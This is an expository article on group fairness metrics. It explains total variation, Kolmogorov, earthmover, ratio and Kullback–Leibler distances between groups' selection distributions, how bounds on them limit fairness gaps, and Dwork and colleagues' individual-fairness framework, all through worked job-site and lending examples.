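# Fairness metrics as distances between the selection distributions of groups

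## Groups, selection distributions and four ways to measure their distance

A fairness metric is a number that measures how differently a decision system treats groups of people, such as men and women or applicants of different races. The system may screen job applications, rank candidates, recommend products or decide who sees an advertisement. Researchers have proposed dozens of such metrics, and many of them measure how far apart the groups' outcomes are. Statisticians can measure that distance in several ways, and the choice matters, partly because a limit on one well-chosen distance limits many narrower gaps at once.

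Such measurements are useful for many commercial systems. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) discusses an advertising network that collected web visitors' browsing history, location and shopping behaviour and assigned each visitor to one of 66 market segments. The lender Capital One then used the segment to decide which credit card to show. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Meta discriminated by gender when it showed job advertisements to users, as Berty Bannor, a lawyer at the Dutch women's rights organisation Bureau Clara Wichmann, described in Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi* (October 2026). The human rights group Global Witness had earlier paid Facebook to run real vacancies with gender-neutral pictures and wording, and found that Facebook showed them selectively by gender.

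A small invented case is enough to show how the measurement works. A job site shows each user one of four types of job, which run from best paid (type 1) to worst paid (type 4). Men and women receive them with these probabilities:

| Job type | Men | Women | Gap | Men: this type or better | Women: this type or better | Larger probability ÷ smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 1.6 |
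| 2 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |

A group's selection distribution gives the probability that a member of the group receives each possible outcome. For men, these probabilities are 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. A selection rate is the share of a group that receives a particular favourable outcome. If the favourable outcome is a type 1 job, the selection rates are 40% for men and 25% for women. If an auditor instead counts either of the top two job types as favourable, the rates are 70% and 55%.

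Dwork and colleagues model a system that gives each person a probability distribution over outcomes, and a group's distribution is the average of its members' distributions. The figure of 0.40 could therefore mean that every man has a 40% chance of seeing a type 1 job, or that 40% of men always see one and the rest never do. Both cases produce the same selection distribution, so any distance between selection distributions has the same value in both.

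An auditor has to estimate the probabilities from counts, which can be small. *Gender Bias in Generative AI-assisted Recruitment Processes* (2026) tabulated the job titles that a generative model suggested for candidates. The model suggested human resources roles to five women and one man, operations, technical and manufacturing roles to six men and three women, and product, data and research roles to twelve women and twelve men. The difference between the genders was not statistically significant (chi-squared test, p = 0.27). A distance computed from so few people would be above zero even if the model treated the genders identically.

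### Three parity criteria

Let O be the outcome that a person receives, A the person's group, and Y the person's qualification, with Y = 1 for qualified and Y = 0 for unqualified. Demographic parity, which many papers call statistical parity, requires the same distribution of outcomes in every group:

P(O = o | A = a) = P(O = o | A = b) for every outcome o and all groups a and b.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed two alternatives that take qualification into account. Their Y is whatever the system tries to predict, for instance whether a borrower repays a loan. Equalized odds requires equal selection rates across groups among the qualified, and also among the unqualified:

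P(O = o | A = a, Y = y) = P(O = o | A = b, Y = y), for all o, a and b, and for both y = 0 and y = 1.

Equal opportunity keeps only the y = 1 half of equalized odds. Qualified people must have the same selection rate in every group, but the rates for unqualified people may differ. Hardt and colleagues mostly worked with yes-or-no decisions, where two groups with equal acceptance rates also have equal rejection rates, and so the same selection distribution. All three criteria therefore require two selection distributions to be equal. Demographic parity compares whole groups, and the other two compare people with the same qualification.

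Comparing whole groups can give a different result from comparing equally qualified people when the groups have different base rates. A group's base rate is the share of its members who are qualified, or who have the outcome the system tries to predict. Suppose 80% of the job site's male users and 50% of its female users are qualified for type 1 jobs, and the site ignores gender. It shows qualified users types 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, and never type 4. It shows unqualified users types 2, 3 and 4 with probabilities 0.30, 0.20 and 0.50, and never type 1. Men then see type 1 with probability 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40 and type 4 with probability 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10. Women see each of these types with probability 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25. These are the numbers in the table, so the site there satisfies equalized odds perfectly but fails demographic parity.

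Hardt and colleagues would object to holding such a site to demographic parity, because this criterion rules out even a perfect predictor when base rates differ. They add that a firm can meet demographic parity by choosing qualified people from one group and unqualified people from another, so long as the percentages match. Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018) argue instead, in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, that differences in measured merit often come from racism, poverty and other structural disadvantage, and that a fairness definition should correct such differences rather than codify them. The disagreement is mainly about where the gap between 80% and 50% came from, which the selection distributions cannot show. An auditor can measure distance under either view. One who prefers equalized odds computes it among qualified users and again among unqualified users, and for this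 site gets zero both times.

### Four distances

Two distributions are rarely exactly equal, so it is useful to measure how far apart they are. Let p(o) be the probability that a man receives outcome o, and q(o) the probability that a woman does.

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of outcomes. With finitely many outcomes, it equals half the sum of the absolute differences, ½ Σ |p(o) − q(o)|. For the job site this is ½ × (0.15 + 0 + 0 + 0.15) = 0.15. The sum is halved because it counts each shift in probability twice, once where probability is missing and once where it is added. Dwork and colleagues say that two groups have statistical parity "up to bias ε" if their total variation distance is at most ε. With only two outcomes, the distance equals the gap in selection rates, as *Avoiding Disparity Amplification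 under Different Worldviews* (2018) points out. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) describes it as the smallest fraction of probability that must be reassigned to make the distributions match. Here the site would have to show 15% of women a different type of job.

Total variation ignores the order of the outcomes, so reordering the job types leaves it at 0.15. This is appropriate for outcomes without a natural order, such as the city a job is in, but it discards information when the outcome is pay.

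Kolmogorov distance applies to ordered outcomes and is the largest gap between two groups' shares at or above any cut-off. In the "this type or better" columns of the table, the gaps are 0.40 − 0.25, 0.70 − 0.55 and 0.90 − 0.75, all equal to 0.15, so the distance is 0.15. *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression* (2021) uses this distance to define approximate parity for numerical predictions, where an employer or lender may later put the cut-off anywhere. Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*, note that it does not change under any increasing transformation of the scale. The distance is therefore the same whether type 1 pays slightly more than type 2 or ten times as much.

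Earthmover distance, also called Wasserstein-1, does depend on how far apart the outcomes lie. It is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. At the job site, 0.15 of women's probability has to move three steps, from type 4 to type 1, so the distance is 0.15 × 3 = 0.45 rank steps. On an ordered scale, the distance can also be computed by adding up the gaps between the cumulative shares, here 0.15 + 0.15 + 0.15. Gibbs and Su give the general form of this method.

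The 0.45 is also the average difference in job type between men and women at the same percentile. *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (2026) explains that pairing values at the same percentile matches two distributions on a line with the least total movement. If we line up the men from best job to worst, do the same with the women, and compare people at the same position, the man has a type 1 job and the woman a type 2 from the 25th to the 40th percentile. From the 55th to the 70th it is type 2 against type 3, and from the 75th to the 90th type 3 against type 4. Everywhere else they match. So 45% of the pairs differ, each by one step, which gives the average of 0.45. The same paper describes stricter distances that use the root-mean-square gap (0.67 steps here) or the largest gap at any percentile (one step).

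Earthmover distance can be measured in any unit. If the four types pay $40, $30, $25 and $20 an hour, the earthmover distance is 0.15 × $20 = $3 an hour, which here is also the difference between men's and women's average pay. The Kolmogorov distance is still 0.15.

Ratio distance, also called max-divergence, is the logarithm of the largest ratio between two groups' probabilities for the same set of outcomes. Checking single outcomes is enough, because the ratio for a set cannot exceed the largest ratio among its members. The two ratios other than 1 are 0.40/0.25 = 1.6 for the best-paid type and 0.25/0.10 = 2.5 for the worst-paid. The distance is therefore ln 2.5, or about 0.92, because women are 2.5 times as likely as men to be in the worst-paid type. If one group never receives an outcome that the other sometimes does, the distance is infinite. The four-fifths rule in US employment practice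 also compares groups by a ratio, but only for selection rates.

Changing the women's distribution while leaving the men's alone pulls the four measures apart:

| Women's probabilities, types 1 to 4 | Total variation | Kolmogorov | Earthmover | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.30, 0.20, 0.25 (the original) | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.92 |
| 0.25, 0.45, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
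| 0.25, 0.45, 0.05, 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 1.39 |
| 0.25, 0.15, 0.35, 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 0.40, 0.30, 0.29, 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 2.30 |

In the second row, the women who miss out on type 1 jobs get type 2 instead of type 4. This lowers only the earthmover and ratio distances, and only earthmover distance reflects how far down the scale those women would otherwise have gone. Only total variation counts every mismatch equally, wherever it occurs, so it gives the third and fourth rows the same value. Kolmogorov distance separates those two rows because it depends on whether the losses accumulate on one side of a single cut-off, and it can be calculated without the pay figures. The last row has the smallest values on three measures but the largest ratio distance, because ratio distance is the measure that reacts to rare outcomes, in this case a type 4 job that one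 man in ten and one woman in a hundred see.

Differences and ratios also behave differently when an outcome becomes scarcer for everybody. If both selection rates for type 1 jobs are divided by ten, to 4% and 2.5%, the difference shrinks from 15 percentage points to 1.5, but the ratio stays at 1.6. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) makes this point about face verification, where a system with a high overall error rate can have a large difference between groups even though the relative differences are small. The right measure depends on the harm. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) calls the choice normative and therefore leaves the distance unspecified in its auditing framework. That seems correct, although the type of outcome already excludes some options. For example, a Kolmogorov distance requires ordered outcomes, so it can't be computed over four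 cities unless they are ranked first.

### More than two groups

With three or more groups, each pair has its own distance, and the usual approach is to take the largest. *From Fragile to Certified* (2025) defines demographic parity for k groups as a limit on all k(k − 1)/2 pairwise gaps. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) subtracts the lowest group value from the highest, which for a single selection rate gives the largest pairwise gap. Its groups may combine attributes. For example, Black men, white men, Black women and white women make four groups and six pairs. Foulds and colleagues use ratios instead, and require that no outcome's probability differ by more than a factor of e^ε between any two such groups. Pairwise distances can vary widely within one dataset. In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), which compares racial groups on income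 data, the earthmover distance is 0.256 between the groups labelled Asian and Other, and 0.143 between Other and Black.

The alternative is to compare each group with the whole population. *Fair Regression* (Agarwal, Dudík and Wu, 2019) limits the Kolmogorov distance between each group's predictions and the whole population's, and allows a different limit for each group. *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing* (2023) takes the largest gap between any group and the average across groups. This approach needs only k comparisons for k groups, but a population average depends on the groups' sizes. If half of the job site's users are women, each gender's total variation distance from the average is 0.075. If women are 10% of users, the distance is 0.015 for men and 0.135 for women.

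Some metrics also multiply each group's gap by its share of the population. For the job site, that product is 0.0375 when women are half of the users and 0.0135 when they are a tenth, although the site treats women the same in both cases. Foulds and colleagues criticise a well-known metric of this kind, subgroup fairness, because it makes an extreme disparity look more acceptable the smaller the minority is. These metrics use weights because estimates for small groups are unreliable and weighting helps to prove that results from a sample carry over to the population. Unweighted worst-pair measures are exposed to that noise. Ratios are affected most, because one group with a rate near zero can dominate the result. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* therefore also reports the worst group's error rate divided by the geometric mean of all groups' rates, which is less sensitive to a single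 very low rate.

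## Why a bound on one distance limits many fairness gaps

An auditor can report many gaps between groups for a single system, such as differences in selection rates, average pay or attention received. Most of these gaps are differences between two averages. *From Fragile to Certified* writes equalized odds and several related criteria as the difference between a classifier's average output over two sets of people. Total variation distance limits all such differences at once, provided the quantity being averaged has a smallest and a largest possible value.

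### A limit on every bounded average

Let f assign each outcome a number between a and b, such as its hourly pay. If the selection distributions of two groups are at total variation distance d, then the groups' averages of f differ by at most (b − a)d.

To prove this, start with the difference between the averages, Σ f(o)(p(o) − q(o)). Subtracting a from every f(o) does not change it, because p and q each add up to 1 and the differences p(o) − q(o) therefore add up to 0. So the gap equals

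Σ (f(o) − a)(p(o) − q(o)).

The factor f(o) − a lies between 0 and b − a. Outcomes that the second group receives more often contribute zero or less, so dropping them cannot lower the sum. Each remaining outcome contributes at most (b − a)(p(o) − q(o)). The differences p(o) − q(o) over these outcomes add up to d, because the two distributions differ most on the set of outcomes where p exceeds q. The gap is therefore at most (b − a)d, and swapping the groups gives the same limit in the other direction.

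For any p and q, the gap reaches the limit of (b − a)d when f equals b wherever p exceeds q and a everywhere else. No tighter limit therefore follows from a, b and d alone.

On the job site with four job types, the total variation distance between men and women is 0.15. If the types have weights of 1, 0.63, 0.50 and 0.43 (1/log₂(k + 1) for position k, a common model of how attention falls with rank), the average weight is 0.732 for men and 0.6465 for women, a gap of about 0.085. The weights span 1 − 0.43 = 0.57, so the limit is 0.57 × 0.15, which is also about 0.085. The gap equals the limit because men and women differ only in how often they see type 1 and type 4, which have the highest and lowest weights. If the women who miss out on type 1 jobs saw type 2 instead of type 4, the distance and the limit would stay the same, but the gap would fall to (1 − 0.63) × 0.15, or about 0.056.

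A small distance does not guarantee a small gap if the range is wide. Suppose one group has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $100,000 bonus and the other has none. The total variation distance is only 0.001, but the average bonus differs by $100.

### Later steps that ignore group

The outcome that an auditor measures is often followed by another decision. For example, a recruiter may or may not phone a user who has seen a job advertisement. If this later step depends on the outcome but not on the group, it cannot increase the distance between the groups. Suppose the step turns outcome o into result r with probability K(r | o) for both groups. For any set R of results, the chance of ending up in R after outcome o is between 0 and 1, and a group's overall chance is the average of that chance over its selection distribution. The inequality for bounded averages, with b − a = 1, then limits the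 difference between the groups' overall chances to d. This holds for every set R, so the total variation distance between the groups' result distributions is at most d.

For instance, a recruiter might call half of the users who saw a type 1 or type 2 job and a tenth of the others. Men then receive a call with probability 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.38, and women with probability 0.5 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.32. The distance drops from 0.15 to 0.06.

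The condition is strict because the later step may depend only on the outcome and on chance. It does not cover a recruiter who reads the user's CV, even if the recruiter is never told the user's gender. Rychener, Taşkesen and Kuhn (2022) point out in *Metrizing Fairness* that one can usually infer a deleted attribute with high reliability from the rest of a person's data. If CVs reveal gender, the recruiter could phone every man and no woman, and the distance would rise to 1.

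*Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) builds a method on this property. In its setting, a data owner sells information about people to outside firms and can't control what those firms do with it. The owner uses a neural network to turn each person's record into a list of numbers, called a representation, and sells only that. Because the representation is the only input to a firm's classifier, the classifier's selection rates for two groups can differ by at most the total variation distance between the groups' distributions of representations. This limit holds whether the firm cares only about accuracy or is trying to discriminate.

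Representations can contain many numbers, which makes the distance hard to compute directly. Madras and colleagues therefore train a second network, the adversary, to predict each person's group. Its score is the share of one group it classifies correctly, plus the share of the other, minus 1. The best possible score equals the total variation distance. On the job site, the best strategy is to predict "man" for type 1 and "woman" for everything else, which correctly classifies 40% of men and 75% of women and scores 0.15. If there are as many men as women, these predictions are right 57.5% of the time.

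An imperfect adversary scores too low and so understates the distance. Gupta, Ferber and colleagues (2021), in *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation*, object that a more powerful adversary may later find bias that the training adversary missed. Overfitting is another problem. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, compared their method with six others on three datasets, training each 20 times on different samples. Several methods, including those of Madras and colleagues and of Gupta and colleagues, met the chosen limit on validation data but often exceeded it on test data.

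Luo and colleagues hold back a tenth of the training data and run a separately trained adversary on it. They release the representation only if the upper confidence limit on the gap is below the user's threshold. With a permitted failure rate of 10%, the method stayed within the threshold in at least 90% of runs. The guarantee still assumes an optimal adversary, which they approximate with a trained network. It therefore protects against unlucky samples, but not fully against a firm with a better network.

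### Smaller families of quantities

Total variation distance covers every bounded quantity, and an auditor may care about only some of them. The alternative is to choose a family F of functions and measure the largest gap within it:

D(p, q) = the largest value of |average of f under p − average of f under q|, over all f in F.

Distances of this form are called integral probability metrics, and the functions in F are their test functions. Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues (2009), in *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification*, list the family behind each of the common ones:

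- All functions with values between 0 and 1 give total variation distance. Sriperumbudur and colleagues let the values run from −1 to 1, which doubles the distance, so a published figure of 0.30 may mean the same as 0.15 here.
- Cut-off functions, which equal 1 on one side of a cut-off and 0 on the other, give Kolmogorov distance.
- Lipschitz functions, which change by at most one unit when the outcome changes by one unit, give earthmover distance. That this matches the definition by least movement is a classical result, the Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem.

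Each distance is the largest gap in its family, so it is at most ε exactly when every gap in the family is at most ε. Rychener and colleagues interpret the test functions as people's preferences. Someone who judges a hiring system before knowing their own group, abilities or tastes would want expected satisfaction to be nearly equal across groups, whatever their tastes turn out to be. A small bound on the distance guarantees this for every taste in the family. Rychener and colleagues conclude that there is no objective conceptual reason to prefer Kolmogorov distance, the usual choice for numerical predictions, to the others. But the choice of family determines whose preferences count, so an auditor should be able to defend it.

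Each distance also limits the gaps of some functions outside its family. Multiplying a function by a constant multiplies its gap by the same constant, so a quantity that changes by at most L per step has a gap of at most L times the earthmover distance. Kolmogorov distance limits the gap in any quantity that only rises or only falls along the order, because such a quantity is a constant plus a weighted sum of cut-offs. The attention weights, for example, give everyone 0.43, plus 0.07 for type 3 or better, another 0.13 for type 2 or better, and another 0.37 for type 1. The gap at each cut-off is at most the Kolmogorov distance, so the gap in average weight is at most 0.07 + 0.13 + 0.37 = 0.57 times that distance.

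The next table applies the three limits to the attention weights. Men's probabilities stay at 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10.

| Women's probabilities, types 1 to 4 | Actual gap in average weight | Limit from total variation | Limit from Kolmogorov | Limit from earthmover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.30, 0.20, 0.25 | 0.085 | 0.085 | 0.085 | 0.167 |
| 0.25, 0.45, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.056 | 0.085 | 0.085 | 0.056 |
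| 0.25, 0.45, 0.05, 0.25 | 0.066 | 0.171 | 0.085 | 0.111 |

All three limits hold in every row, but which is tightest depends on where the probability moves. Earthmover distance gives the tightest limit when women drop a single step from type 1 to type 2, where the weights change fastest. In the last row, the limit from Kolmogorov distance is half the limit from total variation.

That advantage disappears for a quantity that does not follow the order. Suppose types 1 and 3 are full-time jobs and types 2 and 4 are part-time. With the probabilities in the last row, 60% of men and 30% of women see a full-time job. This gap of 0.30 is twice the Kolmogorov distance of 0.15, but the total variation distance, which is 0.30, still bounds the gap.

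The distances also limit one another. Kolmogorov distance never exceeds total variation, because every cut-off function is a bounded function. Gibbs and Su show that earthmover distance is at least the total variation distance times the smallest distance between two outcomes, and at most the total variation distance times the largest. If four job types are in a line, each one step from the next, and the total variation distance is 0.15, the earthmover distance is between 0.15 and 0.45. The first two rows of the table have these two extreme values. Gibbs and Su also note that total variation is at most 1 minus the smallest ratio between the groups' probabilities, so a limit on ratio distance also limits differences. A limit on differences does not limit ratio distance, because a small difference can be a large ratio when both rates are low.

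Continuous scores can be arbitrarily close together, so earthmover distance no longer limits total variation. If every man scores 0.700 and every woman 0.699, the earthmover distance is 0.001, but a cut-off at 0.700 selects all the men and none of the women. *Wasserstein-based fairness interpretability framework for machine learning models* (Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues, 2020) shows that earthmover distance adds up the gaps in selection rates at all possible cut-offs. It is low here because only cut-offs between 0.699 and 0.700 separate the groups.

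Continuous scores also make total variation hard to estimate. Two finite samples usually share no exact value, so the total variation distance between the raw samples is 1 even if the underlying distributions are identical. An auditor who wants total variation for a continuous score has to group the scores into bins, train an adversary or assume something about the shape of the distributions. Sriperumbudur and colleagues prove that sample estimates of earthmover distance, by contrast, converge to the true value.

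With three or more groups, all these limits apply to each pair. If an auditor has compared each group only with the whole population and found each within d of it, any two groups are within 2d of each other.

### Kullback–Leibler divergence

Many methods for training models control a different measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between two groups' probabilities:

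KL(p, q) = Σ p(o) ln(p(o)/q(o)).

For the job site, the divergence is 0.40 × ln 1.6 + 0.10 × ln 0.4, or about 0.096. The order of the groups matters, since starting from the women's distribution gives 0.112. The divergence is infinite if the second group never receives an outcome that the first group sometimes receives.

Kullback–Leibler divergence belongs to the f-divergences, which average a convex function of the ratio p(o)/q(o). Sriperumbudur and colleagues prove that total variation is the only non-trivial distance that is both an f-divergence and an integral probability metric. Kullback–Leibler divergence therefore has no family of test functions, and a separate result has to connect it to fairness gaps. Pinsker's inequality does this:

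total variation distance ≤ √(KL/2).

Pinsker's original inequality had a weaker constant, which Kullback, Csiszár and Kemperman independently improved to the best possible one (Canonne, 2022). Combined with the inequality for bounded averages, the improved version limits the gap in the average of any quantity between a and b to (b − a)√(KL/2). For the job site, √(0.096/2) is about 0.22, while the actual distance is 0.15, so using KL loosens the limit on the attention gap from 0.085 to 0.125.

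Pinsker's inequality is useless once the divergence reaches 2, because its limit is then at least 1. *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) recommends the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality for that range. Its limit, √(1 − e^(−KL)), always stays below 1. At a divergence of 2 it is 0.93, which still allows a large gap between groups.

A small total variation distance, on the other hand, does not ensure a small divergence. In the earlier example where one man in ten and one woman in a hundred see a type 4 job, total variation is 0.09, but the divergence is 0.156, higher than the divergence of 0.096 for the original probabilities.

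Researchers also use mutual information, which measures how much an outcome reveals about a person's group. It is the average divergence between each group's distribution and that of the whole population, weighted by group size. *A Unified View of Group Fairness Tradeoffs Using Partial Information Decomposition* (2024) uses the mutual information between group and prediction to measure the demographic parity gap, and the same quantity conditional on the true label for equalized odds.

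Processing a representation also cannot increase its mutual information with group, and developers had relied on this property to argue that representations with little information about group must lead to fair decisions. Gupta and colleagues point out that the argument is incomplete, because the property by itself implies nothing about selection rates. They complete the argument by proving that the mutual information is always at least some increasing function of the selection-rate gap.

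Pinsker's inequality gives a simple version of such a theorem. Let one group make up a share π of the population. Its total variation distance from the population average is (1 − π)d, and the other group's is πd. By Pinsker's inequality, the two divergences are at least 2(1 − π)²d² and 2π²d². Weighting these by the group sizes gives a mutual information I of at least 2π(1 − π)d², and therefore

d ≤ √(I / (2π(1 − π))).

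If half of the job site's users are women, the mutual information I is about 0.025 and the limit on d is 0.23. If only 10% are women, the same amount of mutual information allows a distance of up to 0.38. A fixed limit on mutual information therefore protects small groups less, as do metrics that multiply a gap by a group's size. Luo and colleagues also found that limits based on mutual information were typically too loose to be practical, and relied on an adversary instead.

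### Criteria that involve qualification

These limits on selection distributions do not apply to equal opportunity. As Hardt and colleagues warned, the distance can be zero while a firm chooses qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other. Similarly, in experiments reported in *Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport* (2024), methods that aimed at demographic parity did not necessarily achieve parity among people with similar relevant characteristics.

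The direct solution is to measure the distance among qualified people only. The results above then apply to them, and the equal-opportunity gap is at most that distance. Equalized odds needs a second distance, among unqualified people. Madras and colleagues add the gaps for qualified and unqualified people, while *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) takes the larger.

An auditor can also use a single distance for everything, by comparing the joint distributions of selection and qualification. Each person then falls into one of four categories: selected or not, and qualified or not. Let d be the total variation distance between two groups' distributions over these categories. Write r_a and r_b for the groups' base rates, and t_a and t_b for their selection rates among the qualified. The equal-opportunity gap then satisfies

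|t_a − t_b| ≤ d / max(r_a, r_b).

The proof applies the inequality for bounded averages to a quantity that equals 1 − t_b for people who are qualified and selected, −t_b for people who are qualified and rejected, and 0 for everyone unqualified. These values span a range of 1, so the averages in the two groups can differ by at most d. The average is r_b × (t_b(1 − t_b) − (1 − t_b)t_b) = 0 in group b and r_a(t_a − t_b) in group a, so r_a|t_a − t_b| ≤ d. Exchanging the groups gives r_b|t_a − t_b| ≤ d, and dividing by the larger base rate gives the tighter limit on |t_a − t_b|.

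The same argument for unqualified people replaces each base rate r with 1 − r. If the equalized-odds gap is the larger of the two gaps, it is therefore at most

d / min(max(r_a, r_b), max(1 − r_a, 1 − r_b)).

Suppose that 50% of one group and 48% of the other are qualified. An employer selects 60% of the first group's qualified applicants, 55% of the second group's, and 10% of unqualified applicants in both. The joint distributions are then 0.036 apart. The limit on the equal-opportunity gap is 0.036/0.50, or 7.2 percentage points, and the actual gap is 5 points. The limit is much weaker when few people are qualified. If only 5% of each group were qualified, an employer could select every qualified applicant from one group and only 28% from the other at the same distance of 0.036.

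Unequal base rates cause a different problem. Being qualified is one of the events that the joint distributions describe, so d can't be smaller than the difference between the base rates. The job site has an equal-opportunity gap of zero for type 1 jobs, but because 80% of men and 50% of women are qualified, its joint distributions are 0.30 apart, which gives a limit of 0.30/0.80 = 0.375. The site can't lower this limit by changing whom it selects. Unequal base rates also make some fairness criteria conflict with each other. When base rates differ, it is better to measure separate distances among the qualified and the unqualified.

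The joint distance is more useful when base rates are close, because it limits several other gaps. Selection rates differ between groups by at most d. Accuracy rates also differ by at most d, because whether a decision matches a person's qualification depends only on the person's category. Swapping the roles of selection and qualification in the proof shows that the share of selected people who are qualified differs between groups by at most d divided by the larger selection rate.

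### Which distance limits which gap

In each row of this table, d is the value of the distance in the first column.

| Distance | Distributions compared | Gaps it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | Outcomes in whole groups | Any selection rate: d. Average of any quantity between a and b: (b − a)d |
| Kolmogorov | Ordered outcomes or scores in whole groups | Selection rate at any cut-off: d. Average of any quantity between a and b that only rises or only falls along the order: (b − a)d |
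| Earthmover | Outcomes or scores with distances between them | Average outcome: d. Average of any quantity that changes by at most L per unit: Ld |
| Ratio | Outcomes in whole groups | Ratio of any two selection rates: e^d. Difference in any selection rate: 1 − e^(−d) |
| Kullback–Leibler | Outcomes in whole groups | The same gaps as total variation, with √(d/2) in place of d |
| Total variation | Outcomes among the qualified | Equal opportunity: d |
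| Total variation, measured twice | Outcomes among the qualified, and among the unqualified | Equalized odds: the larger of the two distances |
| Total variation | Selection and qualification jointly | Selection rate and accuracy: d. Equal opportunity: d / max(r_a, r_b). Equalized odds: d / min(max(r_a, r_b), max(1 − r_a, 1 − r_b)) |

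## Two proposals that derive group gaps from stable treatment

To use any of these limits, an auditor first has to measure a distance between the outcomes of groups. Two proposals instead start by limiting how much a system's decisions may change when its input changes. Dwork and colleagues limit how much decisions may differ between similar people, then calculate how large a gap between groups can still arise. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, limit how much overall predictions may change when the make-up of the population shifts, and show that familiar fairness gaps already measure this change.

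### Similar chances for similar people

Dwork and colleagues assume a similarity measure d(x, y) for the task at hand. It is near 0 for two people whom the system should treat alike and near 1 for two very different people. A rule M gives each person a probability distribution over outcomes and has to satisfy

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y) for every pair of people x and y,

where D is either total variation distance or ratio distance. This is a Lipschitz condition, like the one on the test functions of earthmover distance, but applied to people instead of outcomes. If D is total variation and two loan applicants are 0.1 apart, their chances of approval can differ by at most 10 percentage points.

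The condition rules out most sharp cut-offs, because a cut-off gives opposite decisions to two people who are almost identical. Fair rules therefore usually involve chance. A rule that gives everybody the same distribution always satisfies the condition. The firm may choose the rule with the smallest expected loss among those that satisfy the condition, and it can find that rule by linear programming.

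Because the condition compares individuals, it can prevent abuses that equal selection rates allow. Dwork and colleagues mention firms that interview enough minority candidates to satisfy an audit but take less care to choose the strongest ones. The firms can then use the poor interview results to excuse further discrimination.

### The largest gap that such rules allow

Treating similar individuals similarly does not guarantee equal selection rates, since one group may have more members whom the measure places near the top. Dwork and colleagues define the bias between groups S and T as the worst case:

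bias(S, T) = the largest value of (selection rate in S − selection rate in T), over all yes-or-no rules that satisfy the condition.

Considering only yes-or-no rules is enough. If a rule has many outcomes, we can merge the outcomes that S receives more often into "yes" and the rest into "no". The merged rule still satisfies the condition, and its gap equals the total variation distance between the original selection distributions. The bias therefore also limits that distance and the gap in every bounded average.

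If D is total variation, d obeys the triangle inequality and no two people are more than 1 apart, then by the main theorem the bias equals the earthmover distance between the groups. This distance is the smallest average distance, measured by d, that can be achieved by pairing members of S with members of T, so it compares people rather than outcomes.

Half of the proof needs only such a pairing. Let h(x, y) be the share of pairs that match person x in S with person y in T, and let s(x) be the chance that the rule selects x. Then

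selection rate in S − selection rate in T = Σ h(x, y)(s(x) − s(y)) ≤ Σ h(x, y) d(x, y).

This holds for every pairing, including the one with the smallest average distance. To show that some rule reaches the limit, Dwork and colleagues write the search for the worst rule as a linear program. Its dual, a second program with the same optimal value, is the search for the pairing with the smallest average distance. If D is ratio distance, the earthmover distance is still an upper limit on the bias, but they leave open how close the bias can come to it.

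Suppose a lender sorts applicants into three levels of creditworthiness. Neighbouring levels are 0.2 apart, so low and high are 0.4 apart.

| Creditworthiness | Share of men | Share of women | Chance of approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Middle | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Low | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The pairing with the smallest average distance matches 70% of men with women at the same level, 20% of men (all high) with low women, and 10% (also high) with middle women. The average is 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.10, so no rule that satisfies the condition can approve men and women at rates more than 10 points apart. The rule in the last column reaches this limit by approving 56% of men and 46% of women. A lender who approved all high applicants and no others would approve 50% of men and 20% of women, but this breaks the condition because middle and high applicants are only 0.2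 apart.

A regulator could calculate the limit from the similarity measure and the make-up of the two groups before the lender makes any decisions. The regulator would only need to know that the lender's rule satisfies the condition, not how the rule works.

### When the groups are far apart

The limit is of little use if the groups differ greatly. In an example from Dwork and colleagues, a minority makes up 10% of the population, and credit scores split everyone into a low and a high cluster. The low cluster contains 90% of the minority and 10% of the majority, which are equal numbers of people. A lender shows an attractive loan to the high cluster and a worse one to the low cluster.

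If people in the same cluster are at distance 0 and people in different clusters at distance 1, the earthmover distance between the groups is 0.8. The condition allows the lender to show the better loan to 90% of the majority and 10% of the minority. Dwork and colleagues accept that this can seem fair, since people who are more able to repay see a better offer. But the condition also allows a hostile lender to replace the worse advertisement with an insulting message, which would drive away 90% of the minority and only 10% of the majority.

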